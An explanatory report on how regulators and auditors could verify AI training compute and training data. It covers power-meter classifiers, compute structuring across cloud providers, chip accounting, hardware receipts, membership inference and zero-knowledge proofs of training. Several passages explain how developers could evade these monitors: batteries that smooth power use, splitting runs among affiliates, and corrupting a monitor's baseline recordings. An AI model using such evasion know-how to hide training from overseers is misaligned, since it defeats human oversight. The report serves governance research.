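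These detection rates come from simulated power data in which the main job had 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. That share may be realistic for a building that one developer rents, but in a building with fifty customers, a single training run might draw only a few per cent. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false detection. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could hide a training run by smoothing out its power use.

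### Ten true alarms and thirty false ones

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when few workloads are training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. If a provider applied it to 1,000 workloads, of which 10 were training, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 30, so about three in four alarms would be false.

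The result depends on how common training is:

| Training workloads per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

In the experiment, 97% of alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs were training. A provider that serves mostly inference should expect a much lower share of correct alarms. Heim and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

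The provider could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

A better remedy is to start with billing records. Most customers rent too few chips to train a model that any threshold covers, so the provider can ignore them. If only 20 of the 1,000 workloads were large enough to train such a model and two of those were training, the same error rates would produce two true alarms and, on average, about 0.5 false alarms. The provider could then investigate each alarm, beginning by asking the customer about it.

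A second test would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm nearly all of the 10 true alarms in the original example and only about one of the 30 false ones. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a scientific simulation that resembles training on one meter may also resemble it on another.

Many cloud customers train models openly, so an alarm that detects training does not imply wrongdoing. For most purposes, the provider needs to know whether the work matches what the customer declared.

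### Checking the declaration directly

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The monitor therefore needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it, and relying on such examples was the weak point of the earlier classifiers.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model. The declared work was inference (answering requests) and sitting idle. A monitor based on the current flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

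At that rate, 12,000 chips would produce nearly 1,400 false alarms an hour if the provider treated each chip separately. A large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, so the provider could wait for many simultaneous alarms. Whether this would work depends on how often false alarms coincide, which an experiment on one chip cannot measure.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A provider would notice that mistake immediately, but it might not notice if the operator had secretly trained a model while the checker made the recordings. The monitor can then learn to accept training. A fairly small amount of training in the recordings was enough to make it miss some hidden runs without raising any alarm on honest work. Running a known training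 job as a test exposes some of these failures, but not all.

This suits chips with one fixed purpose better than chips used for research. If Alder's engineers tried a new kind of job every day, the monitor would flag each one until somebody recorded it. The export rule's exemption for recommender systems looks like a better fit, since the customer promises to use the chips for nothing else. But a company that ranks products for shoppers probably retrains its ranking model regularly. The monitor would have to distinguish that training from language-model training, and the declared work in Kimpson's experiment included no training.

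### When the physical label differs from the legal one

Even with a perfect classifier, a provider could undercount the compute used for reinforcement learning. While the model generates its attempts at a task, the chips are running inference, and the classifier would correctly label those hours as inference. But the European Commission counts the attempts towards the threshold for systemic risk, so a provider that added up only the hours labelled as training could place a model below the threshold when the model was actually above it.

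The provider might notice data flowing from the chips that generate attempts to the chips that train on them. If Alder stored the attempts and trained on them three months later, the link would be much harder to see. The provider could then report the total compute as an upper limit, but it would need Alder's records to work out how much of it counted.

Each provider can also measure only its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model that RAND, a US research organisation, used to examine the training run behind BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, a developer could have split the work into jobs small enough to escape notice, a tactic known as compute structuring. Every provider involved could have classified its own jobs correctly without detecting the full training run.

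## Can computing be added up across several providers?

BLOOM was small by the standards of 2026, but a developer could divide a much larger run in the same way. Alder, for example, could train one model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 operations, each taking about 28 million chip-hours on H100s, and rent the chips for each stage from a different cloud provider. At the end of a stage, it would save the model and continue training on the next provider's chips. The run would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, more than the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws, but each provider could truthfully report a job of less than half the threshold.

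Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large sum of cash into deposits too small to report, a practice known as structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the term to AI and proposes a way to detect the practice. A developer can run the parts of a training run one after another, as Alder does, run them in parallel and keep them synchronized, or disguise the work as something else. Seferis and Fist consider the first tactic the most straightforward and affordable because the training itself hardly changes.

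### Five assumptions

The detection method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run training at the frontier.
2. Providers can measure each job's operations and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs to one another or to a central body, with identifiers in place of customers' names.
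5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months. If the method forces a developer to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as a success, because the rest of the field will have moved on.

The second and third are close to what large providers already do. The fourth is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

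Whether the first assumption holds depends on the threshold. Few companies can rent out the 30,000 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10^26 operations. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 takes only about 3,000, and probably well over ten companies have that many. The fifth assumption makes sense for a developer that wants to compete, but it is weaker for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, because that model would still be dangerous if it were finished three years late.

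### Sorting the jobs

Each provider first sorts its jobs into three classes. Any job that the customer declares as training is "training". For other jobs, the provider checks whether total operations, operations per second, and traffic between machines exceed fixed thresholds. The job is "training" if all three do, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none do.

The thresholds are deliberately low. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest sorting jobs at 10^24 operations, so that the sum can include jobs a hundred times smaller than the limit. They would set the speed threshold low enough that a developer below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation.

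A developer cannot get under these thresholds by faking activity, because fake activity can only add to what the provider measures. But the method also flags a lot of legitimate work. A chatbot running on 3,000 H100s would exceed the threshold for speed and, within eleven days, the one for total operations, so the provider would class it as potentially training even if it never changed a weight. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think few companies operate at that scale and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run.

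### One total for each customer

The next step is to gather all of one customer's possible training jobs from every provider and add up the computing used by those that ran one after another. Jobs that ran at the same time are added only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. A last check combines the two cases. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates the customer.

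Alder's three stages add up to 12 × 10^25, so the method flags them. Because the list includes jobs that customers have booked but not started, a regulator could learn of the problem before the third stage begins.

The data condition for simultaneous jobs exists because sites that train one model together normally have to exchange an amount of data about the size of the model after every batch of training examples. For a model with 400 billion weights stored in 16 bits each, that is 800 gigabytes per batch, or 40 million gigabytes over 50,000 batches. Seferis and Fist would set the limit a few orders of magnitude below such a total. Handing a saved model from one provider to the next takes a single 800-gigabyte copy, which is well below such a limit. That is a good reason to add up sequential jobs whether or not anyone saw data move between them.

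It also means that three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 operations each would produce the same total as Alder's one large model, although no law with a threshold of 10^26 would apply to any of them. The largest developers would always be flagged, since they use far more than 10^26 operations a year across all their work, and the pooled total adds little to what everybody already knows about them. It is more useful for finding a company that nobody expected to be training a large model.

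### When the total misses a run

If Alder rents the first stage, its affiliate Birch rents the second, and a start-up that Alder quietly funds rents the third, the central body sees three customers with 4 × 10^25 operations each and flags none of them for passing 10^26. If each provider made up its own customer numbers, nobody could match them across providers, even if Alder rented all three stages under its own name. The pool needs a common identifier, backed by an ownership check that connects Birch to Alder.

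Dean and Larsen list external compute among the attacks on their own scheme that worry them most, partly because it can happen without explicit deception. The total can also miss chips in a developer's own data centres. Such a developer is nobody's customer, so its chips are counted only if the law requires it to report as a provider.

The other failure occurs when little data passes between sites. If parts of a model could train almost independently, the method would treat simultaneous jobs as separate and never add up their compute. Advances in distributed training may make such runs more practical. This is the only failure case, as Seferis and Fist call it, only if their third assumption holds and providers know who is behind each account.

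Evidence from outside the providers' job records, such as chip tracking, can fill some of these gaps. Chip tracking works regardless of whose name is on the account. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites may be able to work together as one large one. Manufacturers would register the chips they produce, and inspectors would match serial numbers against the chips on site. Suppose chip sellers delivered 60,000 H100s to three providers whose records cover only 55,000. Somebody would have to explain the other 5,000, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year.

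Financial records are another source of evidence. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. If three companies split the run, each pays only part of the bill, but Birch and the start-up still need the money for their parts. An auditor could check Alder's accounts for a loan or investment that matches those amounts. The funding is harder to trace if a cloud provider accepts shares in the developer as payment.

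Whistleblowers can report a run that left no suspicious record. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in effect because they depend so much on how many people know and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew about a hidden run and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%, compared with 10% if only five people knew.

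### Capacity minus verified uses

Compute accounting starts from the chips instead of the jobs. The auditor works out what all the chips could have done in a period and subtracts every use that somebody has checked:

unexplained remainder = capacity − verified uses

If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the developer's claim holds for those chips, whatever name was on the account and however many jobs the work was divided into. As in nuclear material accounting, the result depends on measurement error and covers only the stock the auditor knows about.

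Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying agreements between states into three tasks. Inspectors would check that declared uses follow the rules, that declared uses account for all activity in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The third task is large, since Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had access to less than half the world's total at the end of 2025. Accounts limited to those five would leave out the rest.

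Adding up capacity across providers requires a common unit, since one may rent out Nvidia's H100s while another uses Google's or Amazon's own chips. Dean and Larsen convert everything to H100-equivalents and want companies to publish the conversion rates. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s by the measure in the US export rule. The real ratio varies with the work, because some jobs depend more on memory than on arithmetic. A developer that could choose the ratio could understate its capacity.

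Auditors can leave some chips out of the count. Scher and Thiergart see promise in grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 60 years to perform 10^26 operations, and its outside connections would be too slow for it to share training work with other pods. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

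The slow connections still have to carry text so that the pods can answer customers' requests. A model's attempts at reinforcement learning problems are also mostly text, so the pods could generate attempts for a model that trains elsewhere, and these attempts count towards the EU's threshold. A limit on connections therefore works much better against hidden pretraining than against hidden reinforcement learning.

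### A month on 10,000 H100s

A data centre that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations. If auditors verify what 9 × 10^24 of those operations were used for, about 1.3 × 10^24 remain unexplained.

That could be a hidden job, but it could also be an error in the assumed utilisation:

| Actual utilisation | Operations delivered | Left after verified uses |
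|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | Almost nothing |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A difference of five percentage points in utilisation is as large as the whole remainder. This hardly matters for this data centre, because 1.3 × 10^24 operations is about 1% of the 10^26 threshold. But the error grows with the number of chips. For 64,000 H100s running for a year, five points of utilisation amount to 10^26 operations, enough for one complete run at the threshold. For a million H100s, a single point would be enough for three such runs. Compute accounting could therefore give strong evidence about a small or medium-sized data centre, but on its own it cannot show that one of the largest developers stayed below 10^26 operations in a year.

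Counting chip-hours instead of operations doesn't remove the problem. The operator could record that the verified work took all 7.2 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation. If the work actually ran at 40%, it needed only 6.3 million, leaving 0.9 million chip-hours for other work. To detect this, the auditor has to know how fast the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed as an unsolved research problem.

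Honest developers also perform operations they may not declare. To save memory during training, a chip can discard intermediate results and calculate them again when it needs them. In the usual approximation, this means running the model forwards twice for each token, so the chip performs eight operations per parameter instead of six. A developer that declares 10^25 operations may therefore have performed 1.33 × 10^25. If it also repeated an eighth of the work after crashes, the total rises to 1.5 × 10^25.

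An auditor who subtracted the declared figure from the chips' total would find 5 × 10^24 operations unaccounted for, even though the developer had hidden nothing. Another developer could hide a job of that size and claim the gap was recomputation. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need to look at the code or repeat some of the work.

### Repeating a sample of the work

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a design for this in 2023. Chips would occasionally record the weights held in their memory, and their owner would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

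In re-running, a checker starts from a version of the model that the developer saved during training, repeats the next segment of training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next saved version. If a run of 10^25 operations has 10,000 segments and 5% of them are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If only one segment were false, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Repeating 60 segments would take 128 H100s about two weeks.

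The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the rounding slightly. The checker therefore has to accept results that differ by a small margin. The repeated segment also gives some indication of how fast the work can run, which helps with the utilisation problem, but it is an imperfect guide because 10,000 chips usually lose more time waiting for one another than 128 do.

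Scher and Thiergart see two large obstacles. The checker needs the developer's code and weights, which could be among a government's most sensitive secrets in a dispute with another government. Both sides would therefore have to trust the data centre that repeats the work to report whether the records match and to leak nothing else, and building such a data centre is, in their words, "a tall order". A determined cheat might also prepare code and data to fool a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues call for tests that would detect such deception.

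### Meters and hardware receipts

External sensors can check the capacity figures without access to code. The 10,000 H100s draw up to 7 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the operator reported 700 of them as idle but kept them busy, they would add roughly 0.4 megawatts, which a meter on the right part of the building could detect. Power is a less exact guide to how many operations a busy chip performed, since chips also use power to move data.

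Baker and colleagues also describe network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Taps would reveal much more than power meters, but they would also handle the developer's secrets, so both sides would have to inspect the devices before trusting them.

A hardware receipt is a statement that the chip, or a secure processor beside it, signs with a secret key. It might give the number of operations, the start and finish times, and a digital fingerprint of the weights in memory. An auditor could add up receipts from several providers without relying on any provider's logs. Anybody who extracted the key could forge receipts, so the key needs strong physical protection. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that, if opened, would destroy the chip.

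Fingerprints could also connect jobs when customers' names do not. If the weights at the end of Alder's first stage matched those at the start of Birch's, the two receipts would belong to one run. Changing a single weight in between would change the fingerprint, so jobs without a match could still belong to the same run. An auditor could therefore ask about every job that started from trained weights without a matching earlier receipt. Many companies legitimately start from downloaded models, and they would have to say which ones.

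### How good are estimates from outside?

Without access to logs, researchers estimate training compute from clues such as a model's price, its performance and the size of its developer's data centres. Anthropic's recent statements suggest that such estimates can be far off. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish made the same point. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that many of the models released that year took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

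Similarly, in an earlier case, Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, corrected a published piece after Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but it labels the figure "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range includes the threshold, so the estimate can't be used to determine whether the model was above or below it.

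A few assumptions can change a compute estimate a lot, as the discussion under backslashN's post shows. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series initially took 3 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov halved the number of chips and assumed 16-bit numbers, which together cut the estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25. To keep the new estimate consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also assumed that the chips serving the model work less efficiently.

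An auditor can use estimates like these to decide where to ask questions, but should not enter them in the account as verified uses, because overestimating a known run makes a hidden one easier to miss. If an auditor credited Alder with 3 × 10^26 operations for a run that took 7.5 × 10^25, the extra 2.25 × 10^26 would appear to be explained, although it would be enough for two more runs above the threshold.

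Anthropic's figures also make the task harder because the remainder an auditor can safely ignore depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Commenters on backslashN's post worried that secret projects would be easier than the designers of compute-based agreements had assumed. Nesov was less pessimistic, noting that the most capable models may still need 10^26 operations or more.

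McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, and expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold also makes an auditor's errors matter more. If the auditor's estimate of utilisation were off by five percentage points, a complete run at the threshold could go unnoticed among 6,400 H100s in a year, compared with 64,000 at the earlier threshold of 10^26.

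### What auditors could use now

The methods differ widely in how soon anyone could rely on them. Scher and Thiergart's time estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong government support.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Providers' billing, traffic and power records | Already in use for running the business |
| Totals for each customer across providers | Partly in place; needs shared identifiers and a duty to report |
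| Counting chips on site | Less than a year, if inspectors have access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation needed |
| Pods with slow outside connections | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running samples | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps and power sensors for accounting | Need further design and testing |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Less than two years to design and test one version |
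| Strong security built into the chip | Perhaps three to five years |

Much of the delay arises because these researchers assume the opponent is a government with the money and skill to tamper with hardware. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that such a government could get around both the built-in and the attached devices until research made substantial progress. An auditor checking a company under domestic law faces an easier problem, because a court can order the company to open its records and punish its managers for lying. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

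The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed would have access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. Without new hardware, they could compare Anthropic's logs with its chip counts and repeat parts of a run on its machines. To find compute missing from the logs, they would also need to get invoices directly from Amazon, Google and every other company that rents chips to Anthropic.

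## Can a developer prove which data went into a model?

An auditor could account for every one of Alder's chip-hours and still not know which text Larch learned from. Evidence about the training data has to come from the files, from records of the training run or from the model itself.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work out a file's contents from its hash. Someone who can guess the contents can check the guess by hashing it, so adding a random number to a short record, such as a phone number, before hashing it is safer.

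A commitment uses a hash to fix a choice without revealing it. If Alder publishes the hash of its training files on 1 March and shows an auditor the files in June, the auditor can hash them again to check whether Alder has changed them. Until then, outsiders know only that Alder has settled on some set of files.

A Merkle tree does the same for a large collection and lets Alder reveal one file at a time. Alder hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove that one transcript belongs to a collection of a billion documents, Alder shows the auditor only the transcript and about 30 hashes, which total roughly a kilobyte, without revealing the other documents.

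A commitment alone does not show that anyone trained on the files. Alder could commit to a library of children's books and train Larch on something else.

### Was this item used, and was nothing else used?

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that a developer uses to convince a checker which data produced a given set of weights. The checker can use such a proof to answer two different questions.

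If an author suspects that Alder copied a novel, evidence from a single moment in the training run could show whether Alder used it. A regulator who receives Alder's list of datasets wants to know whether Alder used anything else, which takes an unbroken record from the starting weights to the finished model. The insurers also need such a record because Alder promised not to train on their clients' details, and a list that omits those details is weak evidence unless it is complete.

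### Guessing from the finished model

An outsider without Alder's records can try membership inference, which looks in a model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on a particular item. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. The method needed no access to a model's internals and worked on models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon.

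The tester usually looks at the probability a language model gives to each word of a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so many methods compare the probabilities with those from a reference model that was not trained on the text.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these methods often misclassify close neighbours of a training item as training data. Call-centre transcripts are very similar to one another, so if Larch trained on 10,000 of them, it would probably also predict an unseen one from the same call centre easily.

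Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks, which test whether a model was trained on a given text, are unsound as proof. To persuade a judge, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had not used the text. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text, and an outsider cannot retrain the model to find out. Some researchers instead test their method on documents written after the model's training ended. Those documents cover different events, so a method can distinguish them from the training documents by subject matter and appear to work.

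### A model with an almost identical twin

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between a model trained on certain documents and a nearly identical one trained without them. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training in the original order, but replaced a few passages with new documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, choosing at random which of each pair to insert. The institute's own model served as the one trained without the insertions.

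Even with this twin, which no real accuser would have, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had been trained on once, when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents. If an accuser ran it on 10,000 documents, of which the developer had used 100, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag about 99. A refined score with a separate cut-off for each kind of source caught 31.4%, but still missed most of the documents.

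The experiment also confirmed that training on some scientific papers makes others from the same source easier for the model to predict, even if the researchers never inserted them. This gain was almost twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a particular paper.

Use is easier to detect when the model has seen a text repeatedly or when the accuser has many texts to test. The test detected most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. For a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting its use, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An accuser who retrained a reference model from the published recipe would need 14 pairs, and one who used an earlier published version of the model would need 87. A vendor that had sold thousands of transcripts and kept similar ones back might therefore have a case where a single caller would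 not. But Alder publishes no recipe, so the vendor would also need a good reference model.

A developer can also weaken the evidence by training on reworded versions of texts. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that membership inference tests perform much worse in this case, even though the model still learns the texts' content. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own to settle a copyright dispute. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior.

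Zhang and colleagues recommend planting evidence in the data before releasing it. Suppose the vendor draws a number at random from 1,000 possibilities and writes it into its transcripts. Later it measures the probability Larch assigns to each of the 1,000 numbers. If Larch wasn't trained on the transcripts, the vendor's number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. The vendor can calculate this without a twin because it knows exactly how it chose the number. Statistical watermarks in the text work on a similar principle. An accuser can also get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

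These methods can show that a developer used an item, but a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. None of them can show that Alder's list is complete, because the tester would have to think of every text that might be missing from it.

### Saved checkpoints and a committed seed

A developer that wants to prove a claim about its training data can offer far more evidence than the finished model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", a way for a developer to show that it trained a model itself rather than stealing it. The developer keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, and a checker repeats the training between some of them. Other researchers soon found ways to fake such a record with less work than the original training.

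Choi and colleagues wanted a record that would also establish the data. The developer gives the checker its data, code and checkpoints. One danger is that the developer works backwards, looking for a false dataset and starting weights that appear to lead to the real model. To prevent this, they tie the run's random choices to the data:

seed = hash(hashes of all the data items + a random number chosen by the developer)

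The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If Alder removed one transcript from its declared dataset, the seed and the whole order would change, so the checkpoints would no longer match the declared dataset. Alder could try another random number, but it would get another unpredictable order instead of the one it needed.

To test whether the checkpoints fit, the checker relies on a model being better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has not seen. This effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. Choi and colleagues found it in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and, more clearly, in models of up to a billion parameters. It seemed weaker near the end of training. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The checker can then re-run any stretch of training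 that looks suspicious, much as checkers re-run samples for compute accounting.

The trace reveals when a developer left out data it had declared, but it cannot reveal additions because the checker has no copy of the undeclared text to test. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 5% computer code into the data for a single stretch of training. The trace looked normal, but the weights had changed unusually far, and repeating that stretch revealed the difference. The researchers concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor.

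Committing to a seed before training doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts at problems become its training data and nobody can hash them in advance. The researchers allow for data that arrives in large batches, each with its own seed, but the developer still has to fix each batch before training on it.

Confidentiality is the other difficulty. The checker needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and sees the data, code and weights. Alder might allow a regulator this access, but not an insurer.

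### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, as described by Tan, Gascón and colleagues in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), a developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. The training method is harder to hide because it is usually written into the public proof or the program that checks it, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

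Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer commits to the data and the weights, then writes the training calculation as a long list of equations. The developer turns each multiplication of two large tables of numbers, the main operation in a language model, into a claim about sums. The checker tests the claim with random challenges, and a false claim almost certainly fails one of them. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the developer shows that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table.

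A valid proof of every training step would show that, from the point where the proof begins, the developer trained on the committed dataset and on no other data. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced and uses a batch from that dataset, so the developer cannot add an extra file. If the run starts from somebody else's model, the proof does not cover the data used to train that model.

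Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while the main weights stay fixed, took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would therefore take 34 to 69 hours, for two to four minutes of training. If the same ratio applied to Larch's 17.3 million chip-hours, the proof would take about 45 days on all the AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

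These proofs take a lot of computation partly because they use a special kind of whole number, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate calculations with short decimals. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values would take up about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory, although the software can process them one layer at a time.

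The techniques have improved quickly. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, and Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) developed another in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), proving a fine-tuning step took 17 to 31 seconds. That system commits to a list of the data's sources, licences and quotas, and its proof covers whether each training batch respected the quotas.

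Some proofs take less computation because they cover less. *zkLLMPoT* (Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify the outcome of training instead of every step. The developer proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that the auditor chooses. The computation required does not grow with the length of the training run, and the covered part of a test on a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds to prove. But a good score does not identify the training data, since Alder could reach it with either licensed or stolen transcripts.

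*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify large training runs. It cites an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and attributes this to proving the entire computation. In the proposed design, the developer commits in advance to the dataset, the starting weights and the training procedure. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results while a separate device records traffic between the machines. The auditor picks random points, and the developer produces proofs only for those. The proofs would check the arithmetic that the chips actually performed, whereas earlier systems prove an approximation of it. They could also include a running total of operations and fail if it passed a declared limit, so the same record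 would be used to verify both compute and data.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly because the chips would have to calculate in an exactly repeatable order. Nobody has built it, and they think a working version could take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training runs spread over several data centres.

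### What a secure chip can sign

Hardware attestation replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a chip. The attestation is a signed statement, produced by confidential computing, about what ran in the protected part of the chip. In principle, the chip could sign a statement that a program with one hash read files with a second hash and produced weights with a third. The program runs at close to its normal speed, so attestation adds much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

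The statement covers only what the program measures. A chip may sign that Alder ran its approved training code, but unless that code also hashes each batch it reads, the signature doesn't show which data Alder used. Akgül and colleagues similarly write that secure hardware alone cannot show which data a developer used. Alder's 12,000 chips would also have to link their statements so that no chip could pass on weights from an unrecorded run.

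A checker also has to trust the company that made the chip and the design of its protected area. An insurer may accept this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it a liability between governments because a few firms control the designs. They expect custom chips good enough for international verification to take six to ten years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes capturing evidence with network taps and repeating randomly chosen parts of the work on isolated machines instead, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

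### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) combines several of these ideas and aims to let readers of research papers check a training run without paying to repeat it. The system records every update to the weights and repeats a few updates at random during training. Its three participants are the developer's training program, an attesting program that runs beside it on the same machines, and an outside checker who later reads the record.

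At each update, the attesting program does the following:

1. It takes a fingerprint of the current weights and of the optimiser state, the running averages that training keeps for each weight. It also hashes the batch of data that the developer declares.
2. The developer's program performs the update, and the attesting program takes new fingerprints.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from the record so far. If the number falls below a set limit, it repeats the update with the declared code and data and compares the results.
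4. It signs the record, includes a hash of the previous one, and moves on to a new signing key.

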